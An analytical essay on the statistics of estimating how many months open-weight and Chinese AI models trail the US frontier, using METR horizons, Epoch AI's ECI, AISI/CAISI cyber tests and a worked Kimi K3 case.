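METR, a research non-profit, measures time horizons on software tasks at a success rate of 50%. In its January 2026 table, Claude Opus 4.5 has a time horizon of 320 minutes, with a 95% interval from 170 to 729 minutes. The upper limit is 4.3 times the lower one, which is $\log_2 4.3 = 2.1$ doublings. At the doubling time of 89 days that METR gave for the period since 2024, this is six months of progress. UK AISI fitted METR's data for the 80% horizon, with Mythos Preview included, and found a doubling time of four months. At that rate, 2.1 doublings take a little over eight months.

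An interval six to eight months wide is as long as many of the lags that testers want to measure. A horizon of 320 minutes is, by itself, very weak evidence of how many months ahead or behind a model is.

If METR tested two models on the same tasks, the ratio of their horizons is more certain than either horizon. For example, if the long tasks in the suite happen to be easier than other work of the same length, both horizons will be too long, but the error cancels in the ratio if the factor is the same for both. The same happens if the human experts who set the task times were unusually slow. The argument for paired comparisons also applies here, with logarithms of horizons instead of scores.

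If two models each had an interval as wide as Opus 4.5's, each would have a standard error of 0.54 doublings. If their errors were independent, the 95% interval for the gap between them would extend 1.5 doublings either way, or six months at four months per doubling. With a correlation of 0.8 between the errors, a figure chosen only for illustration, it would extend 0.7 doublings, or 2.7 months. A tester can find the real interval with a bootstrap, as Epoch AI does for the ECI, by recalculating both horizons and their ratio for each redraw of the tasks.

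These errors cancel best between models of similar strength. A weak model's horizon depends on short tasks and a strong model's on long ones, so an error in the human times for the long tasks mainly affects the strong model and changes the ratio of the two horizons. If all the recent leaders depend on those few long tasks, the error also changes the slope of the trend.

Many measurements from one suite therefore give less assurance than the same number of independent measurements would. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) compiles a public record of 62 selected AI systems. METR supplied 52 of the 71 quantitative results, and Costa warns that these are not 52 independent replications, because the shared tasks and methods can produce correlated errors.

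The audit also compared versions 1.0 and 1.1 of METR's suite, using seven models that had taken both. Models one doubling apart on the old version were 1.21 doublings apart on the new one, with a 95% interval from 1.02 to 1.39. This doesn't affect a lag calculated entirely within one version, because the gap and the pace change by the same factor. A tester who takes the gap from version 1.0 and the pace from version 1.1 would underestimate the lag by about 17%, getting 6.6 months instead of eight. The factor of 1.21 comes from only seven models, and leaving out any one of them gave a value between 1.13 and 1.28.

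All 26 systems with a METR horizon in Costa's sample are closed, and none of the 35 open-weight models has one. Estimating an open model's lag from these horizons therefore requires first converting its score on another test into a METR horizon, and the confidence interval should include the error from that conversion too.

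## Choosing the rule for when a follower has caught up

The frontier rises in steps, with weeks or months between records, rather than at the steady rate assumed when dividing a gap by a pace. A tester therefore has to decide which past leader the follower matches and from which day to count.

CAISI and AISI pick the nearest comparable model, the past leader whose results look most like the follower's, and count from that leader's release. Epoch AI uses a statistical test and counts from the last day on which the best model was not significantly better than the follower. Other analysts fix a set of score thresholds and measure how long after the leader the follower first crosses each one.

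### The same releases under three rules

In the invented case, Alder released Alder 2, which scored 110, on 1 May, and a model that scored 120 on 1 September. Birch 2 reached 113 on 1 December. The nearest comparable model is Alder 2, three points below Birch 2, so the lag is seven months.

For the statistical test, suppose the gap between two models has a standard error of three points. Alder 3's seven-point lead over Birch 2 is then 2.3 standard errors, which is significant, so Birch 2 has caught up with Alder 2 but not Alder 3. This rule measures the lag from the day before Alder 3's release, which gives three months. The other rule also finds that Birch 2 has matched Alder 2, but its lag is four months longer because it counts from the day Alder 2 took the record.

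The lag depends on the score chosen as the threshold. Alder passed 105 on 1 May and Birch passed it on 1 December, a lag of seven months. The lag is three months at 112 and two months at 102, which Birch 1 passed in July. Averaging the lag over every level between 100 and 113 gives 4.9 months. Epoch AI used a version of this average in October 2025, taking the horizontal distance between the two frontiers across the range of scores.

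| Rule | Counted from | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest comparable model | release of Alder 2 | 7 months |
| Statistical test | eve of Alder 3's release | 3 months |
| Average over all thresholds | Alder's first crossing of each level | 4.9 months |

Threshold methods have trouble with unfinished gaps. Alder has passed 115 and Birch hasn't, so the length of that gap is still unknown, and an average that leaves it out will be too short if Birch is falling behind. One release can also cross several thresholds at once, and counting each crossing separately would count the same pair of models several times. If the tester never ran the first model to cross a level, the gap is measured from too late a date.

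The choice of starting day also affects real estimates. CAISI matched GLM-5.2 to GPT-5.2 and counted 6.1 months from GPT-5.2's release on 11 December 2025. The count is 4.3 months if it starts on 5 February 2026, when OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex came out and the GPT-5.2 models lost the ECI record. The choice of starting day may therefore explain part of the difference between CAISI's six months and Epoch AI's four.

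### Epoch AI's four months, step by step

Epoch AI's analysis of May 2026 goes as follows.

1. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it finds the open-weight model with the highest ECI among those available by then.
2. It lists the models that have held the overall record and the dates on which they took it.
3. It bootstraps its full collection of benchmark scores and refits the ECI to each redraw, which gives every model a new score each time.
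4. Within each redraw, it compares the open-weight model with each past record holder. If the open-weight model scores higher in at least 5% of the redraws, it counts as having caught up.
5. It finds the most recent day on which the record holder was a model that the open-weight one has caught up with. The time since then is that day's lag, and the average over all days is four months.

The refit in the third step estimates three kinds of number. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which introduced the method behind the ECI, predict the score of model $m$ on benchmark $b$ as

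$$\text{score}(m,b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b(C_m - D_b)\big),$$

where $C_m$ is the model's capability, $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty and $\alpha_b$ sets how steeply scores rise with capability. Their data had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Each redraw of such a table omits about 37% of the scores, so a model's estimate changes most if it depends on a few results.

If Epoch AI instead requires the open-weight model's ECI to be higher than the leader's, the average lag rises from four months to six. For example, on 28 May the best open-weight model with an ECI was Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot, which scored 151.6. The frontier passed that level on 18 November 2025, when Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 153.5, so the lag under this stricter rule was 6.3 months.

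On 20 April, when Kimi K2.6 came out, the same rule gave a lag of only 5.0 months. The lag then grew by one day each day until a better open-weight model appeared, and Epoch AI's average includes this waiting time. CAISI and AISI measure the lag on the follower's release date, when it is shortest.

Because the frontier rises in steps, a small difference in score can also change the lag by months under the strict rule. Z.ai's GLM-5.1, released on 7 April, scored 149.94, and GPT-5 scores exactly 150 because Epoch AI uses it to fix the scale. Under the strict rule, GLM-5.1 had not caught up with GPT-5 and was eight months behind. With another tenth of a point, its lag would have been counted from a later record and been at least two months shorter.

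Epoch AI also requires results on at least four benchmarks before it gives a model an ECI. DeepSeek V4 Pro came out on 24 April and had no ECI in the May analysis. If it was stronger than Kimi K2.6, the analysis overestimated the lag at the end of the period.

### Why more noise shortens the lag

If the errors follow a bell curve, a follower that wins 5% of paired redraws is 1.645 standard errors behind, so the rule counts a follower as caught up if it trails by less than that. For example, if the frontier gains 1.25 points a month and the gap between two models has a standard error of 1.5 points, the rule allows a deficit of up to $1.645 \times 1.5 \approx 2.5$ points, or about two months of frontier progress.

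This illustration uses a pace of 15 points a year. Ho and colleagues estimated that the frontier gains 0.55 units a year on their original scale, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 0.67. GPT-5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were 0.84 units apart on that scale and are 20 points apart on the ECI, so the estimate converts to about 13 points a year, with an interval from 11 to 16.

The next table applies the illustration to a follower that is 7.5 points, or six months, behind a smoothly rising frontier. The last column shows the opposite rule, which counts a follower as caught up only if it wins at least 95% of redraws.

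| SE of the gap | Wins at least 5% | Higher estimate | Wins at least 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 5.3 months | 6 months | 6.7 months |
| 1.0 | 4.7 | 6 | 7.3 |
| 1.5 | 4.0 | 6 | 8.0 |
| 3.0 | 2.1 | 6 | 9.9 |

With a standard error of 4.6 points, the lag under the 5% rule would be zero, even though the follower would be no stronger. A tester who wanted a short lag could get one by using fewer benchmarks, which would raise the standard error. Under the rule, failing to prove a difference counts as a match, a mistake that equivalence tests avoid.

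The 1.5-point row matches Epoch AI's figures of four and six months, but this does not prove that Epoch AI's standard error is 1.5 points. Real frontiers are not smooth, so a small change in the standard error can change the estimated lag a lot. For example, Kimi K2.6 was 2.6 points behind GPT-5.2 Pro, which took the record on 11 December 2025. With a standard error of 1.5 points, that lead is barely significant and the lag on 28 May is 5.5 months. If the standard error is 1.6 points instead, the lead is no longer significant, the starting date moves to February, and the lag falls to 3.7 months.

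There is still a good reason to use the 5% rule. A strict comparison treats a difference of a tenth of a point as real, and no benchmark is that precise. Epoch AI's October 2025 analysis counted DeepSeek-V2 as level with GPT-4, although DeepSeek-V2 scored 125 and GPT-4 scored 126. In the same analysis, Meta's Llama 3.1-405B closed the gap completely for some weeks in 2024 with a score of 128.1, against 130 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The strict rule would have put it at least two months behind, because GPT-4o had scored 128.4 that May. Publishing the lag under both rules, as Epoch AI did in May 2026, lets readers see how much it depends on the choice of rule.

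The gap in points is not adjusted for noise. Epoch AI estimates that the gap has averaged eight points since January, with a 90% interval of 7 to 11. At 1.25 points a month, eight points is a lag of 6.4 months, with an interval of 5.6 to 8.8 months. That interval excludes the four-month lag estimated from the same data. Dividing eight points by four months would give a pace of two points a month, well above any estimate of the frontier's progress.

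The allowance may grow as benchmarks become too easy. *a benchmark is a sensor* estimates how precisely a single score on the private part of FrontierMath Tier 4 determines a model's ECI. A score of 50% determines it to within ± 0.75 points, and a score of 95% only to within ± 4. The calculation relies on a simplified model, and the ECI's own error is smaller because it combines many benchmarks. But if the leaders' scores approach 100% on most of the hard tests, the lag measured by the 5% rule will shrink even if no follower has improved.

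### Wide intervals for models, narrower ones for gaps

In Epoch AI's May table, GPT-5.5 has an ECI of 158.2, with an interval from 155.4 to 165.8. The interval for Kimi K2.6 runs from 148.4 to 159.3. Both intervals are about 11 points wide, which is eight or nine months of progress at 1.25 points a month, and they overlap. Taken alone, they suggest that Epoch AI can hardly tell the two models apart.

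All the models share most of that error. Suppose one redraw puts the leader at 157 and the follower at 149, while another puts them at 164 and 156.5. Each score moves by at least seven points, but the gap changes by only half a point. Epoch AI therefore compares the models within each redraw.

GPT-5's own entry shows that the intervals include this shared movement. Its score is 150 by definition, yet its interval runs from 146.4 to 157.6. If two models with intervals that wide had independent errors, the interval for the gap between them would be about 16 points wide. The published interval for the average gap is four points wide. Some of the difference comes from averaging over several months and models, so the gap between a single pair is probably less certain than the average gap. If the standard error for one pair were 1.5 points, the correlation between the two models' errors would be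 about 0.9.

The May table does not state the confidence level of the single-model intervals. It is probably 90%, the level Epoch AI uses for the average gap. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* also uses 90% intervals, taken from the 5th and 95th percentiles of its redraws. If the level were 95%, an 11-point interval would imply a standard error of 2.8 points instead of 3.3. Neither standard error shows how asymmetric an interval can be. GPT-5.5's interval extends 2.8 points below its score and 7.6 above.

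Other editions of the index have different intervals. The bars in Ho and colleagues' paper show how far one model's capability can move before the fit gets 5% worse, so they are not confidence intervals. In the table behind Epoch AI's comparison of the US and China, which stops in December 2025, GPT-5 has no interval and GPT-5.1's is 3.5 points wide, compared with 9.5 in May. Epoch AI's *Methodology* now says that the two models that fix the scale have no uncertainty and that every other interval describes a model's position relative to them. Such an interval is closer to what a lag estimate requires, but it still doesn't give the error of the gap between two models when neither fixes the scale.

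Epoch AI refits all the scores when new results arrive, so comparing editions gives a rough check on the size of the error. Between the December and May tables, DeepSeek-V3.2 gained 1.9 points, GPT-5.2 gained 1.7 and Gemini 3 Flash lost 1.9. All three were new in December, while seven slightly older models, including o3, Grok 4 and GPT-5.1, moved by 0.6 points or less. The newest models therefore have the least settled scores, and they determine the current lag. A change of 1.9 points corresponds to about a month and a half.

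### Cyber skills: four to seven months, and six to seven

AISI's July 2026 estimate uses the nearest comparable model on two kinds of test. The first is a set of 70 short tasks at four levels of difficulty, with five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, both released four months earlier. The second is The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 computers, which AISI thinks would take a human expert 20 hours. Each model had ten runs, and GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older.

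Under this rule, a lag can only take values that match a past release. The ends of the "4 to 7 months" range correspond to Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, successive versions of one Anthropic model. The range is therefore not a confidence interval, and repeating either test could give a lag outside it.

AISI does not give an error for either match, but the size of the short-task suite gives rough bounds on it. For two models that each solve about half the tasks, the unpaired difference between their success rates has a standard error of 8.5 points if repeated attempts add no information, and 3.8 points if every attempt counts as a new task. Models whose success rates differ by seven points, or perhaps even 16, could therefore appear to perform similarly. The models performed similarly at all four difficulty levels, though the hardest has only eight tasks. The matching closed models were also the same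 when AISI gave the models 20 times as many tokens on its full suite of 96 tasks.

The network test is harder to interpret. AISI shades the area between each model's best and worst run. For ten runs with bell-shaped scatter, that band is typically about twice as wide as a 95% interval for the average, and it widens rather than narrows with more runs. All ten runs also face the same obstacles because they use the same network, so one step that a model can't pass will hold back all its runs. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI calls this comparison weaker evidence because it covers fewer tests, though it found broadly consistent results on its other networks.

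CAISI also matched GLM-5.2's cyber skills to Opus 4.6, as AISI did on its short tasks. This agreement gives some reassurance about the match but none about the lag in months, because two testers who pick the same model will always get the same lag.

On 16 October 2026, Epoch AI estimated that a newer model, GLM-5.3, scored on cybersecurity where the closed frontier had been six to seven months earlier. The estimate uses the Cyber ECI. It adds 34 cybersecurity benchmarks to the general index, which had almost none.

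A follower's catch-up date can have a range of only one month even when its score is uncertain, because the frontier sometimes jumps. On a smooth frontier gaining 1.25 points a month, a 90% interval that narrow would need a standard error of less than 0.4 points for the gap. But the cyber frontier has not been smooth. AISI describes Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, both from April 2026, as some of the largest jumps it has seen. A follower whose score falls inside such a jump gets the same date wherever in the jump it is.

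The two cyber estimates use different tests, followers and rules for a match, so they do not show that the lag grew between July and October. The lag also depends on which date is used for the follower. Abdullahi, in *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, reported that Z.ai was holding back GLM-5.3's weights while it completed safety work, so the lag is shorter if measured to the announcement than to the day anyone could download the model. Sources differ by only six days on GLM-5.2's release date, which CAISI gives as 16 June and Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* gives as 22 June.

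AISI's comparison with its own earlier work is slightly better supported. Through most of 2025, its internal tests put open-weight models six to ten months behind. The old and new ranges overlap, and neither is a confidence interval. But DeepSeek V4 Pro was also only five months behind on the short tasks, so the narrower gap on those tasks does not depend on GLM-5.2 alone.

### How much of the US–China spread is noise?

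In Epoch AI's comparison, Chinese models lagged American models by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. Epoch AI treats two models as equal if their scores are within one ECI point, regardless of the error in those scores.

The maximum lag is mostly real. It is the lag behind GPT-4, which came out in March 2023 and which no Chinese model surpassed until May 2024. Yi-34B, a Chinese model from November 2023, is 8.6 points behind GPT-4 in the May 2026 table. That is more than five standard errors if the gap's standard error is 1.5 points, so chance can't explain why China took so long to catch up. The lag became so long because it grew by a month for every month Chinese developers spent closing one large gap.

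Differences among the shorter lags are harder to trust. On 17 December 2025, the last release date in that table, the best Chinese model was Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, with 145.3 points. The leading American scores earlier that year were close together, at 146.8 for o3 in April, 147.4 for Grok 4 in July and 150 for GPT-5 in August. The lag therefore depends heavily on how many points behind a model can be and still count as caught up.

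| Largest difference that counts as equal | First US model clearly ahead | Lag on 17 December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | o3 | 8.0 months |
| 2 points | Grok 4 | 5.3 months |
| 2.5 points | GPT-5 | 4.3 months |

A one-point error in Qwen3-Max's score would have the same effect as changing the limit by one point. The score's published interval runs from 139.8 to 153.2, though much of that width again comes from uncertainty about the scale or is shared with other models. A fall from eight months to five in this series could therefore be just noise.

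By a rough calculation, eight independent lags with no real differences between them would typically span about three and a half months by chance alone, if each had an error of 1.5 points, or 1.2 months at the usual pace. Epoch AI's minimum and maximum are ten months apart. Steps in the frontier can increase the spread due to chance, as the table shows, and the waiting time between Chinese releases adds more spread unrelated to measurement. Noise could account for most of the difference between a lag of four months and one of eight, but not for the lag of 14 months.

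The average lag also depends on the rule. In October 2025 Epoch AI put the average lag of open-weight models since 2023 at 3.5 months, with a 90% interval from 1.1 to 5.3. Nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight, and Epoch AI says the US–China gap closely resembles the open–closed gap, yet its average lag for China is twice as long. Part of the difference arises because American open-weight models such as Llama 3.1-405B count as followers only in the open-weight series. The rest probably comes from the method. The October analysis ignored differences that were not significant and averaged over score levels, while the US–China analysis ignored only differences of up to one point and averaged over days.

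## How far behind was Kimi K3? One estimate worked from start to finish

Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to release its weights by 27 July. Published estimates of its lag behind the American frontier soon ranged from a couple of weeks to six months. They all describe the same model at about the same time, so most of the spread must come from how people measured the lag.

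### Where the "couple of weeks" came from

The shortest figure is in the headline of Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*, which ends "to couple of weeks". The article retells a South China Morning Post story, Shen (2026), *Why China’s open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety*, and both articles give only "a matter of weeks". The phrase comes from Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank. He wrote that a lag of six to eight months had closed to "something approaching a matter of weeks", but he did not specify two weeks.

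Flanders-China reports no calculation behind the phrase, but it mentions two rankings. One is from Arena, a site where people compare models' answers without knowing which model wrote which. According to The Decoder, Kimi K3 scored 1,679 in Arena's front-end code ranking, ahead of Claude Fable 5 (1,631) and GPT-5.6 Sol (1,618). If Arena's ratings follow the usual chess-style scale, a 48-point lead means that voters preferred Kimi K3's work in about 57% of its comparisons with Fable 5. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) reported that Kimi K3 tied with GPT-5.6 Sol in Arena's broader text ranking and beat the standard version of Opus 4.8.

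When Kimi K3 appeared, GPT-5.6 Sol was seven days old, Fable 5 was 37 days old and Opus 4.8 was 49 days old. A lag of one to seven weeks is therefore a fair reading of Arena's text ranking. The day after Kimi K3 appeared, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it had caught up with the frontier of "just weeks ago".

That reading does not hold for other skills. The Decoder reports that Kimi K3 scored about 39% on FrontierMath Tier 4, or 16 of the 41 private problems, against close to 90% for the best American models. The standard error of that gap is about nine points, so chance cannot explain it. scaling01 noted that on FrontierMath Kimi K3 was still behind GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old. Depending on the benchmark, Kimi K3 was either ahead of every American model or more than seven months behind.

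### Two indexes and two methods

scaling01 tried to get past single benchmarks with two combined measures. The first was the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, on which Kimi K3 scored 57. That put it between Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, so the lag was between 1.2 and 1.6 months, which are simply the 37 and 49 days converted. A straight line between the two models gives 1.5 months. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026) describes the same 57 points as comparable to Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 came out on 23 April, and a tester who chose it as the match would report 2.8 months.

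scaling01 also fitted a curve to each country's record-setting models and measured the horizontal distance between the curves, which came to 2.9 months. This answers a slightly different question, because Kimi K3 is only one of the points that determine the Chinese curve. If it was unusually good for its date, the curve gives it only part of the credit. scaling01 left open whether Kimi K3 was an outlier or the start of a faster trend.

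The second measure was the ECI. Epoch AI had not yet published a score for Kimi K3, so scaling01 first predicted one from the Artificial Analysis score, using the close relation between the two indexes across older models. The prediction was 158.3, with an 80% interval from 154.5 to 162.0. Once early benchmark results were available, scaling01 calculated a preliminary ECI directly from nine tests, some run by Epoch AI and some reported by Moonshot. The result was 155.5, with a 90% interval from 153.9 to 158.2. That score was just above GPT-5.3 Codex, released on 5 February, and below GPT-5.4 Pro, released on 5 March, so the lag was 4.4 to 5.3 months, or 6.1 months using trend lines.

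Other commentators gave rougher estimates of the lag. Interconnects wrote "say 3-5 months", down from a debated six to nine. In *On Kimi K3*, thezvi estimated at least four months, with a median guess of six.

| Estimate | Basis | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Fedasiuk | not stated | "a matter of weeks" |
| scaling01 | Artificial Analysis, neighbouring models | 1.2–1.6 months |
| scaling01 | Artificial Analysis, trend lines | 2.9 |
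| Interconnects | judgement | 3–5 |
| scaling01 | preliminary ECI, neighbouring models | 4.4–5.3 |
| thezvi | judgement | at least 4, probably 6 |
| scaling01 | preliminary ECI, trend lines | 6.1 |

### Sorting the differences

Most of the spread in scaling01's figures comes from the choice of index. Under the same rule, switching from Artificial Analysis to the ECI adds 3.2 months to the estimated lag using trend lines and 3.8 months using the line between neighbouring models. According to scaling01, Kimi K3 does well on agent tasks and short coding problems, which make up 58% of the weight in the Artificial Analysis index. The ECI includes more of the mathematics on which Kimi K3 did badly.

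Moonshot's selection of benchmarks shows the same thing. Of 35 results it published, 24 were for vision or agent tasks, and none covered serious mathematics, cyber skills or long documents. Kimi K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12. If each benchmark were a coin toss, 19 wins out of 35 would be unremarkable, and a result as lopsided as 12 would be less likely (a two-sided p-value of about 0.09). Only the comparison with Opus 4.8 is decisive, and only for the tests Moonshot chose.

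The rule for "caught up" matters less here. Replacing neighbouring models with trend lines adds 1.4 months to the estimated lag on Artificial Analysis and 0.8 on the ECI. The ECI difference is plausibly due to GPT-5.3 Codex being below the trend. Epoch AI later fitted its own line to the frontier, and the model was 0.9 points below it on its release date. At 14 points a year, that gap is about 0.8 months, so a follower level with GPT-5.3 Codex looks that much further behind when measured against the line.

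Sampling error is larger than the effect of the rule. The 90% interval around the preliminary ECI extends about 2.2 points either way, or 1.8 months at the same pace. None of scaling01's backward-looking lags includes this error. The range of 4.4 to 5.3 months, like AISI's four to seven months, comes from the release dates of two models and is not a confidence interval. Sampling error in the ECI probably cannot explain the difference of 3.2 to 3.8 months between the indexes, which is about twice the 1.8 months. But Artificial Analysis scores have errors too, and scaling01 had no interval for them.

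### The forecast

To estimate the forward-looking lag, scaling01 asked when a Chinese model would match Mythos Preview, whose ECI is about 161 by several conversions. The Chinese trend line reaches 161 on 7 March 2027, 11 months after Mythos Preview's launch. The 90% band around the line reaches it between 28 December 2026 and 18 June 2027, which gives a lag of 8.7 to 14.4 months. The expected wait from Kimi K3's announcement is 7.7 months.

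This interval leaves out the uncertainty in the score of 161, which scaling01 puts at 158 to 166. That eight-point range equals almost seven months of progress at 14 points a year, which is longer than the whole published interval. The forecasts also conflict. Separate lines for Moonshot and Z.ai both reach 161 in late December, more than two months before the line for China as a whole. China reaches a score as soon as any Chinese developer does, so at least one of the lines must be wrong, which is a reason to be cautious about forecasts based on a few releases.

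### Forty-one security flaws

UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3's cyber skills before its weights were public, but they could run only some of their tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model. On ExploitBench, Kimi K3 scored 32.2%, GLM-5.2 scored 24.4% and the leading American models averaged 76.2%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Kimi K3 did not achieve arbitrary code execution, the most severe outcome, on any of the 41 flaws, while the leading American models achieved it on 20 on average.

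The 44-point gap to the leaders is clearly larger than the noise, since its standard error is about ten points even in the worst case for clustering. The 7.8-point lead over GLM-5.2 is much less certain. It is 0.8 standard errors in that worst case and more than five if every flag in three runs is independent, and the published scores don't show which case is closer to the truth.

Kimi K3's overall cyber score has a wide interval because it comes from ExploitBench alone. As a rough guide, 41 independent results at a success rate of 32% give a 95% interval of at least ± 114 points on CAISI's scale. At the 54 points a month estimated earlier for CAISI's overall measure, that is about two months either way. The wide interval covers only skill at writing exploits, so it does not allow for Kimi K3 being better or worse at the other parts of an attack, which the other models' scores include.

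The assessment gives no lag in months, but combining its results with earlier ones gives rough bounds. Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 on both tests. AISI had matched GLM-5.2 to Opus 4.6 on short tasks and to Opus 4.5 on its simulated network, so Kimi K3's lag would be at most 5.3 months by the first match and 7.7 by the second. Kimi K3 scored below the 40.7% that CAISI had measured for GPT-5.5 on ExploitBench a few weeks earlier, so the lag was probably at least 2.8 months. These bounds assume that the two sets of tests are comparable, but GLM-5.2's score differed by three points between them.

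The Decoder offers a reason why Kimi K3's cyber results are weaker than its general ones. Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on the outputs of Anthropic's Fable, a practice called distillation. Anthropic blocks advanced hacking requests, so such outputs would contain little about hacking. This explanation is consistent with the results but unproven, and Dean Ball of OpenAI said distillation could not explain the model's performance. If The Decoder is right, benchmarks on coding and office work would understate the lag in skills the leaders do not sell, such as hacking.

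### One success in ten

Kimi K3 completed all 32 steps of The Last Ones, the network attack, in one of ten runs. Four closed models had already completed it, and the best two did so in six and seven of ten runs. These counts are small enough to compare by hand with Fisher's exact test.

The model with six successes and Kimi K3 had seven successes between them in 20 runs. If the two were equally good, any seven of the 20 runs would be equally likely to be the successful ones, and there are 77,520 ways to choose seven runs from 20. Kimi K3 has one success or none in 2,220 of them, or 2.9%. Doubling that to include equally lopsided results in the other direction gives a p-value of 0.057. The same calculation for the model with seven successes gives 0.020.

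| Comparison | Successes | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 and the second-best model | 1 of 10, 6 of 10 | 0.057 |
| Kimi K3 and the best model | 1 of 10, 7 of 10 | 0.020 |
| Kimi K3 and both together | 1 of 10, 13 of 20 | 0.007 |

One comparison is significant at the 5% level and the other narrowly misses. The first remains significant under Holm's correction for two comparisons, which lowers its limit to 0.025. But the two models are the best of four, and correcting for four comparisons would lower the limit to 0.0125, which neither would meet. Pooling the two leaders gives stronger evidence, although choosing them for their high success rates makes the pooled p-value somewhat too low.

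A single run could have changed the conclusion. If Kimi K3 had succeeded twice, the p-values would be 0.17 and 0.07. If it had never succeeded, the first p-value would be 0.011. The Wilson interval for its true success rate is 2% to 40%, and the interval for the model with six successes is 31% to 83%.

The average number of steps is better evidence, because it also counts how far the failed runs got. Kimi K3 averaged 17 steps and the leading models 28.5. UK AISI / CAISI did not publish the steps for each run, but the averages limit how much the runs could have varied. The variation would be largest if every run had either stopped at the start or finished, and the gap of 11.5 steps would then have a standard error of six, putting it 1.9 standard errors from zero. Real runs stop at many points in between, so the standard error is smaller and the gap is very probably larger than chance would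 produce, on this one network. The gap doesn't measure how much more skill the leaders have because, as TechInformed points out, the steps are not equal units of work. The later ones take longer sequences of actions and more specialist knowledge.

UK AISI and CAISI describe Kimi K3 as "significantly below" the leading models on both tests. The exploit scores and the steps support this, but the count of completed attacks would not have been enough on its own.

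### The score in September

In Epoch AI's data of 1 September 2026, Kimi K3 has an ECI of 157.3, with a 90% interval from 154.7 to 159.7. That is 1.8 points above scaling01's preliminary figure, but within the preliminary interval. scaling01 had expected the direct calculation to be more accurate than the conversion from Artificial Analysis, but the conversion was closer, at one point too high. The older Kimi K2.6 lost 0.6 points between the May and September editions, so a shift of the whole scale does not explain Kimi K3's higher score.

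Kimi K3 was still between GPT-5.3 Codex, at 156.2, and GPT-5.4 Pro, at 158.6, so scaling01's range of 4.4 to 5.3 months did not change, partly by luck. In the September table, a score of 155.5 would be below GPT-5.3 Codex and give a range of 5.3 to 7.1 months. The frontier models' scores therefore need to come from the same edition as the follower's.

With the September scores, the rules discussed in the previous section give these lags for 16 July.

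| Rule | Counted from | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest past leader | release of GPT-5.3 Codex, 5 February | 5.3 months |
| Epoch AI's trend line | line reaches 157.3, about 10 February | 5.1 |
| Straight line between neighbours | about 18 February | 4.9 |
| Follower must score higher | release of GPT-5.4 Pro, 5 March | 4.4 |
| Leader must not be significantly ahead | release of GPT-5.5 Pro, 23 April | 2.8 |

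The estimate in the first row is fragile. Kimi K3 is 1.11 points from GPT-5.3 Codex and 1.22 from GPT-5.4 Pro, so raising its score by less than a tenth of a point would make GPT-5.4 Pro the closer match and shorten the lag by almost a month. The estimate in the last row, which follows Epoch AI's May method of counting a follower as level if it wins at least 5% of redraws, is surprisingly robust. GPT-5.4 Pro's lead is not significant if the standard error of the gap is more than 0.74 points, and GPT-5.5 Pro's lead of 4.4 points is significant if the error is less than 2.7. Any plausible error is between these limits, so the estimate would stay the same.

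Epoch AI's long comparison of American and Chinese models treats scores within one point as equal. GPT-5.4 Pro is just outside that margin from Kimi K3, so by this rule Kimi K3's lag at release is 4.4 months, close to the smallest in the series since 2023. Another quarter of a point would have cut the lag to a record low of 2.8 months.

Some of the July estimates held up better than others. No rule in the table gives a lag of weeks on the ECI, so Fedasiuk's phrase describes particular rankings, not overall capability. Interconnects' three to five months and thezvi's four to six both remain plausible. UK AISI / CAISI updated their cyber assessment on 12 August, but it was still labelled preliminary and gave no lag in months. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that every publicly evaluated model scored zero on Irregular's CyScenarioBench at the end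 of 2025, that closed models first solved some of it in early 2026, and that Kimi K3 has now done the same. That suggests a lag of roughly four to six months on long hacking tasks, though the date of a first success is a noisy measure.

### An error budget in months

The budget starts from the trend-line estimate of 5.1 months because that estimate depends least on which two models are Kimi K3's neighbours.

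Epoch AI's interval extends 2.5 points either side of Kimi K3's score. The frontier line rises 1.18 points a month, so this is equivalent to ± 2.1 months of lag. The 13 record-setting models scatter around the line by about 1.2 points, which makes the line's height in February 2026 uncertain by about 0.75 points, or 0.6 months. The two errors combine to ± 2.2 months. This range is probably somewhat too wide, because errors that Kimi K3 shares with the leaders would cancel in a comparison. If half the variance in its score were shared, the ± 2.1 months would shrink to ± 1.5.

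| Source of error | Effect on the lag of 5.1 months |
|---|---|
| Chance error in Kimi K3's score (90%) | ± 2.1 |
| Height of the trend line (90%) | ± 0.6 |
| Both together (90%) | ± 2.2 |
| Another rule for "caught up" | −2.3 to +0.2 |
| Artificial Analysis instead of the ECI | −3.8 to −3.2 |
| Counting to the planned weights release | +0.4 |
| Leaders' use of models before launch | up to +1.4 |
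| Prompts, agent software and effort settings | unknown |

The first three rows describe random error and belong in a confidence interval. The others are choices or systematic errors, and adding their squares to the random part would give a meaningless number. The 1.4 months for early access is based only on the six weeks between Mythos Preview's internal use and its launch. Moonshot must also have had Kimi K3 for some time before announcing it. The last row could shift the estimate in either direction. thezvi notes that Moonshot ran its benchmarks at maximum effort, typically with far more tokens than Fable or Sol use in similar tests, which would make Kimi K3 look better.

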